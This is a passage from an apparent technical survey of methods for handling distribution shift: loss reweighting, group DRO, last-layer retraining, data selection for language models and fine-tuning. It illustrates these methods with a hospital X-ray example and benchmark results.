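Real networks may stop well short of that limit because convergence is extremely slow, as the table suggests. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) add that theorists have characterised the endpoint exactly only in limited settings. The theory therefore explains why weights lose influence better than it predicts a particular network's boundary. It also doesn't fully explain why networks rely on shortcuts such as the mark from the portable X-ray machine. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that shortcut learning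 also occurs with the squared loss, which does not reward ever larger margins.

### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail of the logistic loss is to blame, rather than the size of the network. They replace it with a loss that falls only like $1/m^{\alpha}$ at large margins. For linear models that can separate the data, they prove that gradient descent then tends towards the direction

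$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{m_i(\theta)^{\alpha}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and all margins must be positive. The weights remain in the formula however long training lasts. For the two patients, with $\alpha=1$, the pneumonia margin ends up $w^{1/3}$ times as large as the healthy one. A weight of 9 therefore leaves the boundary at −0.35 permanently.

Because of the cube root, ordinary importance weights are probably too weak. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for label shift when there are many more input dimensions than examples. The weight on the rare class should be about the cube of the class imbalance, or roughly 1,000 if the imbalance is 10 to 1. With this weight, their method's error falls towards zero in some cases where the maximum-margin solution has an error of at least 12.5%.

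In one experiment, networks were trained on ten times as many cat images as dog images until they classified every training image correctly, then tested on equal numbers of each. Reweighting did not help with the usual loss, which gave 57.8% accuracy with weights and 60.5% without. With the new loss, reweighting increased accuracy from 56.4% to 60.4%, and raising the weights to the power 1.5 brought it to 63.0%. But the usual loss with ordinary weights reached 62.5% when training was stopped early. Further tuning of the new loss, including cubing the weights, increased its accuracy to 67.3%.

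### Stopping early or keeping the parameters small

Early stopping works because reweighting changes the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without reweighting, it learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70.

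They explain this with a simplified model that uses the squared loss. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the model takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn the last distinction as the first, or about 3.2 times for $R=10$. Suitable weights keep this ratio at or below $\sqrt2$, whatever the imbalance. The weighted and unweighted models eventually reach the same solution, so weighting helps only until the unweighted model catches up.

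L2 regularisation preserves the effect of reweighting by preventing the parameters from growing without limit. In the two-patient example, the best boundary for a given $a$ is $-\ln w/(2a)$. If the penalty holds $a$ at 5, a weight of $w = 9$ keeps the boundary at about −0.22. Dropout doesn't preserve the effect, and Byrd and Lipton's explanation is that it doesn't penalise large parameters.

They find this remedy unsatisfying because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to the difference between source and target. The same is true of the stopping time. A developer can still choose either setting by measuring performance on held-out data. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept the version of each network with the best importance-weighted validation accuracy.

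### Training for the worst group

So far the developer has known the target's proportions. If hospital B's mix of patients is unknown, one alternative is to prepare for the worst mix. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_h\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\ell(h(x),y)],$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$. The loss on any mixture of the groups is an average of the group losses, so it can't exceed this maximum.

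Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give an efficient algorithm for this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, rescales them all to sum to 1, and updates the network using the weighted loss. Unlike importance weights, these weights change throughout training.

They tested it on three benchmarks in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, which they built for the purpose, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither,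 and words like "never" are much more common in contradictions.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group where the model does worst. "Equal weighting" means training drew from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation and stopping time for all three methods.

| Benchmark | Smallest group in training data | Ordinary training | Equal weighting | Group DRO |
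|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points relative to ordinary training. Equal weighting did nearly as well as group DRO on the two image benchmarks, so static weights can be effective in large networks with the right regularisation. On MultiNLI, equal weighting did worse than no weighting, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group.

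Group DRO needs regularisation too. When the networks fitted the training data perfectly, every group had almost no training loss, so group DRO had no clearly worse group to prioritise. Worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was then 41.1% with either ordinary training or group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO still did better, with 76.9% against 60.0%. A strong L2 penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 86.7% but lowered that of ordinary training to 37.8%. The penalty forces the network to make some errors on the training data, and ordinary training concentrates them in the rare groups.

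Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This makes the algorithm give more weight to small groups, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

All of this requires a group label for every training example. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) instead detects the atypical examples automatically and rebalances the data, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. That result comes from one run on one dataset, so it is weak evidence.

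### Removing examples instead of weighting them

Subsampling is a cruder way to balance the groups by discarding examples from the larger ones. Unlike reweighting, it can move the maximum-margin boundary, because it may remove some of the examples nearest to that boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling one class clearly changed a network's predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change.

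The obvious drawback of subsampling is that it discards data. Wang and colleagues trained on 3,255 faces from CelebA, of which only 33 belonged to the smallest of the four groups, so a balanced subset had 132 faces. Training on this subset still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.1% to 72.1%, though the results varied a lot between runs. Their new loss with weights reached 53.3%, and group DRO with the usual loss reached 60.4%. But on the imbalanced cats and dogs data, subsampling gave 58.5%, slightly below the 60.5% from using all the data without weights.

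### Retraining only the last layer

A small balanced dataset is more useful when the developer uses it to train only a small part of the network. The earlier layers of a classifier convert each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer is a linear model that turns the features into a prediction. In last-layer retraining, the developer trains the whole network as usual, freezes the earlier layers, and fits a new last layer to held-out data. In the original version, the held-out data contain equal numbers of examples from each group, so the developer needs group labels only for that small set.

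Later work found that retraining could help even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why, using Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are correlated with toxicity.

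Their first hypothesis was based on neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. Larger groups would dominate that average and bias the last layer. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so retraining on them might find a fairer maximum-margin boundary.

The evidence went against this. The features did not collapse even when training ran three times as long as usual. The retrained layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The margins of a group's held-out examples predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

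Hill and colleagues then varied the group balance in both stages of training while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining generally improved on ordinary training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. Without rebalancing, it gave no clear improvement on any of the four benchmarks.

This also explains much of the earlier success with supposedly imbalanced data. On Waterbirds, for example, researchers retrained on part of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Other methods balanced the classes, which partly balances the groups, or gave extra weight to examples the first model got wrong. Equal groups aren't always best, though. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

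Weights can work in the last layer even though they fade in the full network, because the held-out examples often outnumber the useful features, and a linear model then can't separate them perfectly. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out the best weight for two classes whose features form bell curves of equal spread, using the squared loss. If the rare class makes up a share $\pi$ of $n$ examples with $d$ features, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates simplifies to

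$$w=\frac{2(1-\pi)-\delta}{2\pi-\delta},\qquad \delta=\frac dn.$$

With unlimited data, $\delta$ is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary ratio of the class sizes. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, that ratio is 4. With five examples per feature, $\delta$ is 0.2 and the best weight rises to 7. Once $\delta$ reaches 0.4, no finite weight can equalise the error rates.

The theory favours weighting over subsampling when data are limited. When one class makes up 20% of the data, with five examples per feature and class averages four standard deviations apart, its formulas give an error rate of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% with subsampling. In tests on real images, the larger weights clearly beat the ordinary ratio when only 20 examples were available. To apply the formula, however, Stromberg and colleagues had to estimate how many features the network was effectively using, with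 a method they call heuristic. Hill and colleagues also found the opposite on CelebA, where subsampling the groups for the last layer consistently beat weighting them. Unlike the two classes in the theory, those groups involve a misleading feature as well as an imbalance.

Retraining the last layer can work only if the earlier layers have already learned the useful features. Suppose hospital A's network has learned to detect both faint signs of disease in the lungs and the mark from the portable machine, but relies mostly on the mark. A new last layer, fitted to patients in whom the mark does not predict disease, can rely on the signs in the lungs instead. If the network never learned to detect those signs, the developer would have to retrain the earlier layers as well. Networks trained on the standard benchmarks seem to learn both kinds of feature, but Hill and colleagues note that there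 is still no substantial theory of why.

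## Which off-distribution examples are worth training on?

In data selection, a developer leaves out some of the source data instead of reweighting it. This is standard for language models because there is usually far more text available than developers have the compute to train on. The hard part is predicting which examples will improve performance on the target distribution.

### Weights of zero and one

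*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes selection as reweighting in which every weight is either 0 or 1. If a network is large enough to fit all its training data, small positive weights lose their effect as training continues, but removing an example entirely can still move the decision boundary.

Suppose each X-ray again gives a single number, and the training set has healthy patients at −3 and −1 and a patient with pneumonia at 1. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0 for any positive weights on the examples. Removing the patient at −1 moves the boundary to −1.

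In pretraining, a language model is typically trained on most documents only once or a few times and never fits them all, so this argument doesn't apply directly. Selection still matters because a fixed compute budget covers a fixed number of tokens, and a document with a tiny weight takes nearly as much compute to process as any other.

Weighting examples can also work in short training runs. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B for one epoch with weights based on each example's current loss. The model scored 42.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 39.4% when trained on everything without weights and 45.2% with the best selection method. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, weighting narrowly beat every selection method.

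### Matching the target's words

Suppose hospital B has a few hundred discharge letters and wants to find web text that resembles them. Importance weights for whole documents are very hard to estimate, so Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, estimate them from word counts. Their method, DSIR, has three steps:

1. Count the single words and pairs of adjacent words in each document, after assigning them all to 10,000 buckets. Record how often each bucket occurs in the target text ($\gamma_T$) and in the web text ($\gamma_S$).
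2. Give each web document the weight $w=\prod_j(\gamma_T[j]/\gamma_S[j])^{z_j}$, where $z_j$ is the document's count for bucket $j$.
3. Draw the desired number of documents at random, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

If a phrase's bucket is twice as common in discharge letters as on the web, each occurrence doubles a document's weight, so ten occurrences multiply it by 1,024. The weights therefore vary enormously, but drawing without replacement stops a few documents from filling the selection.

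DSIR takes little compute. It selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and papers, in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. Xie and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on text selected to resemble Wikipedia and books. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 82.3 with DSIR and 80.3 with random selection. Taking the documents with the highest weights gave a lower score than DSIR, 81.4, probably because those documents were less varied.

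### Estimating an example's effect on the target loss

A more direct approach is to estimate how much training on an example would lower the loss on the target. Let $z$ be a candidate training example, $z'$ a target example and $\theta$ the model's parameters. One step of gradient descent on $z$, with step size $\eta$, changes the loss on $z'$ by approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}})-\ell(z';\theta)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta),\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rangle.$$

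The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point in similar directions, a gradient step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers it on $z'$, even if the examples look nothing alike.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use this to choose data for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. They first train briefly on a random 5% of the candidates, saving the model after each of four epochs. For each saved version, they compute every candidate's gradient, adjust it for the optimiser, and compress it to 8,192 numbers. They compare only the directions of the gradients, because short responses have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate. They then keep the 5% of candidates that best match the target examples of any one subtask.

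The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B. TyDiQA tests reading comprehension in nine languages, and BBH tests difficult reasoning.

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270,000 examples | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% chosen by DSIR | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

Training Mistral-7B on the 5% of the data chosen by LESS gave better results on all three benchmarks than training it on the full dataset. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one high-end GPU, but once they are stored, selecting data for a new target takes less than a minute.

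Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, apply a related idea to pretraining. They use a datamodel, which predicts the loss on the target from the list of documents in the training set. Theirs is linear, so each document $i$ has a fixed estimated effect $\theta_i$:

$$\hat L_T(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i.$$

Under this model, the best $k$ documents are those with the lowest $\theta_i$. Estimating the effects by training on many subsets would take far too much compute, so Engstrom and colleagues approximate them from the gradients of four small models with 125 million parameters each.

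"DsDm: Model-Aware Dataset Selection with Datamodels" selected web text for three target tasks and tested the resulting models on 15 benchmarks. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the selected text matched one trained with twice the compute on random text. DSIR and a classifier that selects text resembling the target tasks did no better than random selection.

Both gradient methods assume that the effects of examples add up. If so, a second copy of a helpful document would help as much as the first, which is unlikely.

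### Why similar examples may not be useful

Training examples from outside the target distribution can be more informative than examples drawn from it. Suppose the right answer is a straight-line function of one input, plus noise, and the target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1. For a well-specified model, the excess loss on the target is proportional to $\operatorname{Tr}(I_TI_S^{-1})/n$, the quantity in Ge and colleagues' bound. Training inputs from the same range give a trace of 2. Putting half the training inputs at 0 and half at 2 gives about 1.003, so about half as many examples achieve the same excess loss, because distant points determine the slope better. Importance weighting would discard all of these examples. However, if the true function curved between 0 and 2, a line fitted to them would be inaccurate on the target.

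With text, surface features such as language and topic are easy to match but may have little to do with the skill the target task requires. Xia and colleagues used a single Bengali question about a passage to search for training data. A search by word frequency found a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, and a search using the model's internal representations found a Bengali hate-speech detection example. Their method, LESS, selected an English example of answering a question from a passage.

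Engstrom and colleagues found something similar with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. DSIR selected encyclopedic prose, whereas the datamodel selected text such as a dictionary definition and an advertisement that poses a question. For other tasks, the most useful documents often looked like nonsense. The documents the datamodel ranked lowest for SQuAD were incoherent or malformed, but they often contained questions and answers too. Training on them gave worse results than training on randomly selected documents.

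The candidate pool is one likely reason DSIR beat random selection in its original test but not in these two. The Pile contains a lot of code and technical material, so selecting formal prose from it removes much that is irrelevant to GLUE. Engstrom and colleagues started from web text that had already had basic cleaning, so it contained less material that was obviously irrelevant.

### Ranking web pages by their similarity to benchmarks

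Developers often adjust their filters until benchmark scores improve, so the benchmarks already influence which documents they keep. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) makes this influence explicit with benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). The method uses a neural network to convert benchmark questions and 10 million sampled web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It ranks the documents by similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank for any question. It then trains a simple word-based classifier to predict which documents score in the top 10%, and runs the classifier on the whole pool. This avoids computing gradients or comparing every document with every question.

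Over 500 models were trained to compare BETR with DCLM-Baseline, a strong filter whose developers had chosen its examples of good text by trial and error. To reach the same accuracy on ten standard benchmarks, DCLM-Baseline needed 1.8 times as much compute as BETR on one pool of web text and 2.5 times as much on another. Training without a filter needed more than four times as much compute as BETR.

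BETR relies on similarity, which can be a good guide to useful data if it captures the right features. Scoring documents by their average similarity to all the questions, instead of their best match, lowered the trained model's accuracy from 62.2% to 58.2%. A classifier trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages was right 99.5% of the time, but the model trained on the data it selected reached only 59.7%. The classifier may have learned to recognise the format of exam questions, which is of little help in finding useful web pages.

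The gains also varied by task. Compared with no filter, BETR reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but by a factor of only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that matching works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents.

### Narrowing and contamination

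Selecting training data for one benchmark can make a model worse at others. When Mizrahi and colleagues targeted only MMLU, the model scored 53.0% on it. When they targeted only LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the model scored 26.2% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Targeting all ten benchmarks together reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In larger runs, the resulting model scored 66.5% on those ten, against 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline, but only 44.2% on 39 other benchmarks, against 46.3%. A model trained on data selected for the 39 instead scored 46.4% on them and still slightly beat DCLM-Baseline on the original ten. A developer who wants a generally capable model should therefore select for a wide range of tasks and test on different ones.

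Searching for documents similar to a benchmark increases the risk of contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers appear in the training data. If the web pool contains copies of the test questions, the search is likely to find them. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore selected data using only the benchmarks' training questions. From one pool, they also removed documents that shared long strings of words with the test questions. Skipping this removal raised accuracy only from 62.3% to 62.5%, so leaked questions probably explain little of BETR's advantage on that pool.

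The other pool included text paraphrased by a language model. Matching strings of words can't detect a paraphrased test question, so that pool was not decontaminated, and its 2.5-fold saving is less certain than the 1.8-fold saving on the first pool.

### When random selection does as well

Papers that propose a selection method often use different models, pools and amounts of data, which makes their results hard to compare. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested several methods on five tasks, with the same number of training examples for each. They compared gradients with two ways of measuring similarity that take less compute, one using the model's internal representations and the other using a separate text encoder.

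Only gradients reliably predicted which examples would give a low loss on the target, but a lower loss did not always mean higher accuracy. Training on the 500 or so examples that the text encoder ranked closest to the target gave higher accuracy on four of the five tasks than training on those ranked closest by gradients, despite a much higher loss.

Gradient selection did best on three of the five tasks across a range of budgets, but its advantage generally shrank as the number of examples grew from 500 to 10,000. At the larger sizes, random selection often matched or beat the methods that need less compute than gradient selection. With a different candidate pool, those methods were at least as accurate as gradient selection.

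Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on the advantage over random selection. The main term that depends on the number of examples $B$ shrinks like $B^{-1/d}$. If $d$ is 8,192, the number of dimensions in the compressed gradients, going from 500 to 10,000 examples would reduce this term by less than 0.04%, so the bound does little to explain the results. It could be more informative if the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions, as Nayak and colleagues suggest.

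Comparing methods on equal numbers of training examples also ignores the compute needed to select those examples. In one comparison in *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), LESS took 187 GPU-hours to select data, including fewer than two to compare candidates with the targets. A newer method took 58 GPU-hours. LESS takes fewer total GPU-hours only if a developer reuses its stored gradients for a very large number of targets.

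Random selection looks even better when the comparison includes the compute used to select examples. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (2026) examines methods that choose a representative subset of an image dataset. In all 54 comparisons, the method used more compute than random selection of the same number of images. Accuracy was lower than with random selection in 34 comparisons and more than one percentage point higher in only nine. Training on more random images would have achieved even the largest gain with less compute. The comparisons did not involve a separate target distribution, so they are better evidence about compute than about how well selection can correct a shift.

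Some recent results favour selection. In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026), a method that needs no target examples used about 2,500 training examples to match the accuracy that random selection reached with 8,000 on school mathematics problems. Liang and colleagues found that with the larger model Qwen3-14B, three methods beat random selection on four benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points on MMLU. In practice, a selection method is worth using if it beats a larger random sample that takes the same total resources.

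### How strict the filter should be

How strictly to filter also depends on the size of the training run. Using BETR, Mizrahi and colleagues found that keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and about 30% at $10^{23}$. Their analysis assumes an unlimited supply of text, but when text is limited, a strict filter forces the developer to train on the remaining text more than once.

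Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, find that with enough compute it may be best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and compared it with five filtered versions. Small models did better with filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text for enough passes. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped larger models.

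They project that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on the text kept by one standard filter at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 7 billion parameters. They also measured loss on broad collections of text, so the result doesn't show that filtering is unnecessary for a narrow target such as discharge letters.

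Mohri and colleagues think large models tolerate irrelevant text because they can learn to treat it separately from good text. This is robustness to covariate shift, and they do not expect it to extend to concept shift. Text that looks just like the target but gives wrong answers would still teach the model those answers. If hospital B's pool included old letters with drug doses that are no longer safe, the developer would have good reason to remove them even with unlimited compute.

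## How far does fine-tuning on a small target set go?

Suppose hospital B now has 200 labelled X-rays of its own. That is too few to train a large network from scratch without overfitting, but it may be enough to fine-tune one already trained on a large dataset.

### Why the starting point matters

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) points out that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in where they start. The starting point matters because gradient descent with small steps tends to stop at a solution near it. If the network already detects the outlines of lungs and ribs, a nearby solution will probably use those features.

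A simplified case shows how pretraining can reduce the number of target examples needed. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with no noise. Finding the 10,000 unknown weights takes 10,000 examples. If pretraining has already found 100 features whose weighted sum gives the answer, 100 examples are enough. Real networks aren't this simple, but *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) offers a theory in which better pretrained models also need fewer target examples.

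### How much target data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried to measure the saving. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. When target data were scarce, this quantity, the effective data transferred, followed a simple formula:

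$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}.$$

$D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and $N$ is the number of parameters. For the move from English to Python, the estimated values are $k=19{,}000$, $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=0.38$. With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or nearly 500 times the fine-tuning data. The measured curves for that model give a figure closer to 1,000 times, so the formula is accurate here only to within about a factor of two.

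Because $\alpha$ is well below 1, the advantage shrinks as the amount of target data grows. With 3 million characters, the same model's multiplier falls from nearly 500 to about 70. In this formula, making the model ten times larger increases the transferred data about as much as training on a hundred times more Python.

Pretraining could also hurt performance. With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch than after pretraining on text. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, though they did not check whether better tuning would remove it. They also tested only Python as a target.

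Later work has covered more targets. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the same kind of law to heart recordings. Pretraining saved target data on all six tasks, and saved most on the task closest to the pretraining data, which was interpreting adults' recordings. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a different formula to a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and five kinds of target data:

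$$L=(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G)\,f^{-\beta}+E.$$

Here $p$ is the number of pretraining steps, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of either can remove. The transfer gap $G$ is what would remain of the bracket after unlimited pretraining. $G$ ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people, so the value of further pretraining depends heavily on the target.

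### How a new output layer can damage old features

A network trained to predict one set of diagnoses needs a new output layer, or head, to predict another. Developers usually give the head random initial values, so its first predictions are badly wrong. Full fine-tuning trains every layer at once, so gradient descent corrects these errors partly by changing the earlier layers, which did not cause them. Kumar and colleagues call the resulting damage to the earlier layers feature distortion.

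Suppose the severity of an illness is $x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure two signs in an X-ray. The model predicts severity as $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, $b_1=b_2=1$, and the new head $v$ starts at 0. By chance, no patient in the small target set has the second sign, so $x_2$ is always 0 in that set.

Training only the head (linear probing) gives $v=1$ and a model that is right for every patient. Full fine-tuning raises $v$ and $b_1$ together, while $b_2$ stays at 1 because the data contain no information about it. With small steps, $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its initial value of 1, and training ends when $vb_1=1$, at $b_1\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$. The model then predicts $x_1+0.79x_2$, which is correct for patients like those in the sample but underestimates the weight of the second sign by 21%.

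As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues tested training the head first and then fine-tuning all the layers. In the example, the head reaches $v=1$ before the other layers start to change, so no error remains to distort them. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on six image datasets and on ten further test sets that differed from the fine-tuning data.

| Method | Accuracy inside the fine-tuning distribution | Accuracy outside it |
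|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The largest gap appeared when models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and the two-step method 80.7%. But on a near-copy of the fine-tuning data, full fine-tuning beat linear probing by almost ten points. Stopping early did not solve the problem, since full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% against 67.1% for linear probing even when Kumar and colleagues used the outside test data to choose the stopping point.

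A condition that affects one patient in 100 will be missing from about 13% of random samples of 200, so B's 200 X-rays will not cover all of its future patients, and two samples of that size can produce noticeably different models. If the sample represented those patients perfectly, only the middle column would matter, and the choice of method would make little difference. Linear probing is also a reasonable choice for very small sets, since earlier experiments that Kumar and colleagues cite found a consistent advantage for full fine-tuning only above about 30 examples per class.

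The advantage of linear probing over full fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning could do better out of distribution as well as in distribution. A language model that continues to predict text also mostly avoids the problem of a randomly initialized output layer, because it keeps its existing one.

### Moving part of the way

Another option is to fine-tune as usual and then move the parameters part of the way back. If $\theta_0$ are the parameters before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ those after it, the developer uses

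$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\theta_0+\lambda\theta_1.$$

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tested how fine-tuning affects accuracy on shifted data. They used CLIP, a model that learned from captioned web images and can classify pictures without fine-tuning. One version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and averaged 73.3% on five shifted versions of it. Fitting a new last layer to ImageNet while freezing the rest of the network raised ImageNet accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the average on the shifted sets to 71.8%, so freezing the features does not always preserve accuracy on shifted data. Fine-tuning the whole network and averaging its weights with the original ones improved accuracy on the shifted sets by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points.

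A fine-tuned network shares most of its training history with the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks, by contrast, usually gives a network no better than random. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\lambda=0.5$ when the developer knows nothing more about the task. They also found that small changes in training settings could greatly alter performance under shift with no visible change in target accuracy, which makes averaging more attractive as a safeguard that takes little extra computation.

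Newer results broadly agree. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), moving a bird classifier halfway back to its pretrained parameters raised one measure of its performance on a held-out set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3, and its score on the target birds from 91.1 to 91.5. But *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that for two models pretrained on very large image collections, the best average used very little of the fine-tuned parameters.

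The developer can also restrict which parameters training changes. Retraining only the last layer is the extreme case. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices, adds to each the product of two thin matrices, and trains only the thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 8 together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. This saves memory and limits how far the model can drift, but it may also limit what the model learns. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained all parameters because earlier work had found that methods like LoRA usually reach a higher target loss.

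### Overfitting and forgetting

Bethune and colleagues ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens from each of twelve kinds of text. Every model eventually overfitted the small target set, so the researchers compared the versions with the lowest target validation loss.

How soon overfitting sets in depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes models that remained stable over 16 passes through a set of worked reasoning problems when the learning rate declined during training. When the learning rate was twice as high and stayed constant, performance dropped on many tasks, including the mathematics the models were training on.

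Forgetting is a separate problem, because a model can lose earlier abilities while its target loss is still improving. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the increase in loss on the pretraining data as

$$\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the distance the parameters move and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. Moving twice as far would quadruple the forgetting. The approximation holds only for small moves from a well-trained model.

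Lower learning rates help models keep their general abilities during fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters to the same training loss, and those trained at higher learning rates lost more of these abilities. They recommend the lowest rate that does not hurt performance on the target, but their comparison used training loss, so it cannot identify that rate.

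Mixing in a little generic data works remarkably well. If $g$ is the fraction of generic data in the mix, so that the target share is $1-g$, Bethune and colleagues find that the loss on generic text rises by about

$$A\,\frac{D_F^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bg)N\big)^{\alpha}}+E,$$

with constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting is worse with more target data and milder in larger models, and generic data have the same effect on it as making the model larger. Take their smallest model and 30 million tokens of mathematics problems. Without generic data, the formula predicts that the generic loss will rise by about 1.8. With 1% generic data, it predicts a rise of about 0.12. For scientific papers, the same 1% reduces the predicted rise from about 0.7 to 0.2, which is still a large improvement but leaves more forgetting.

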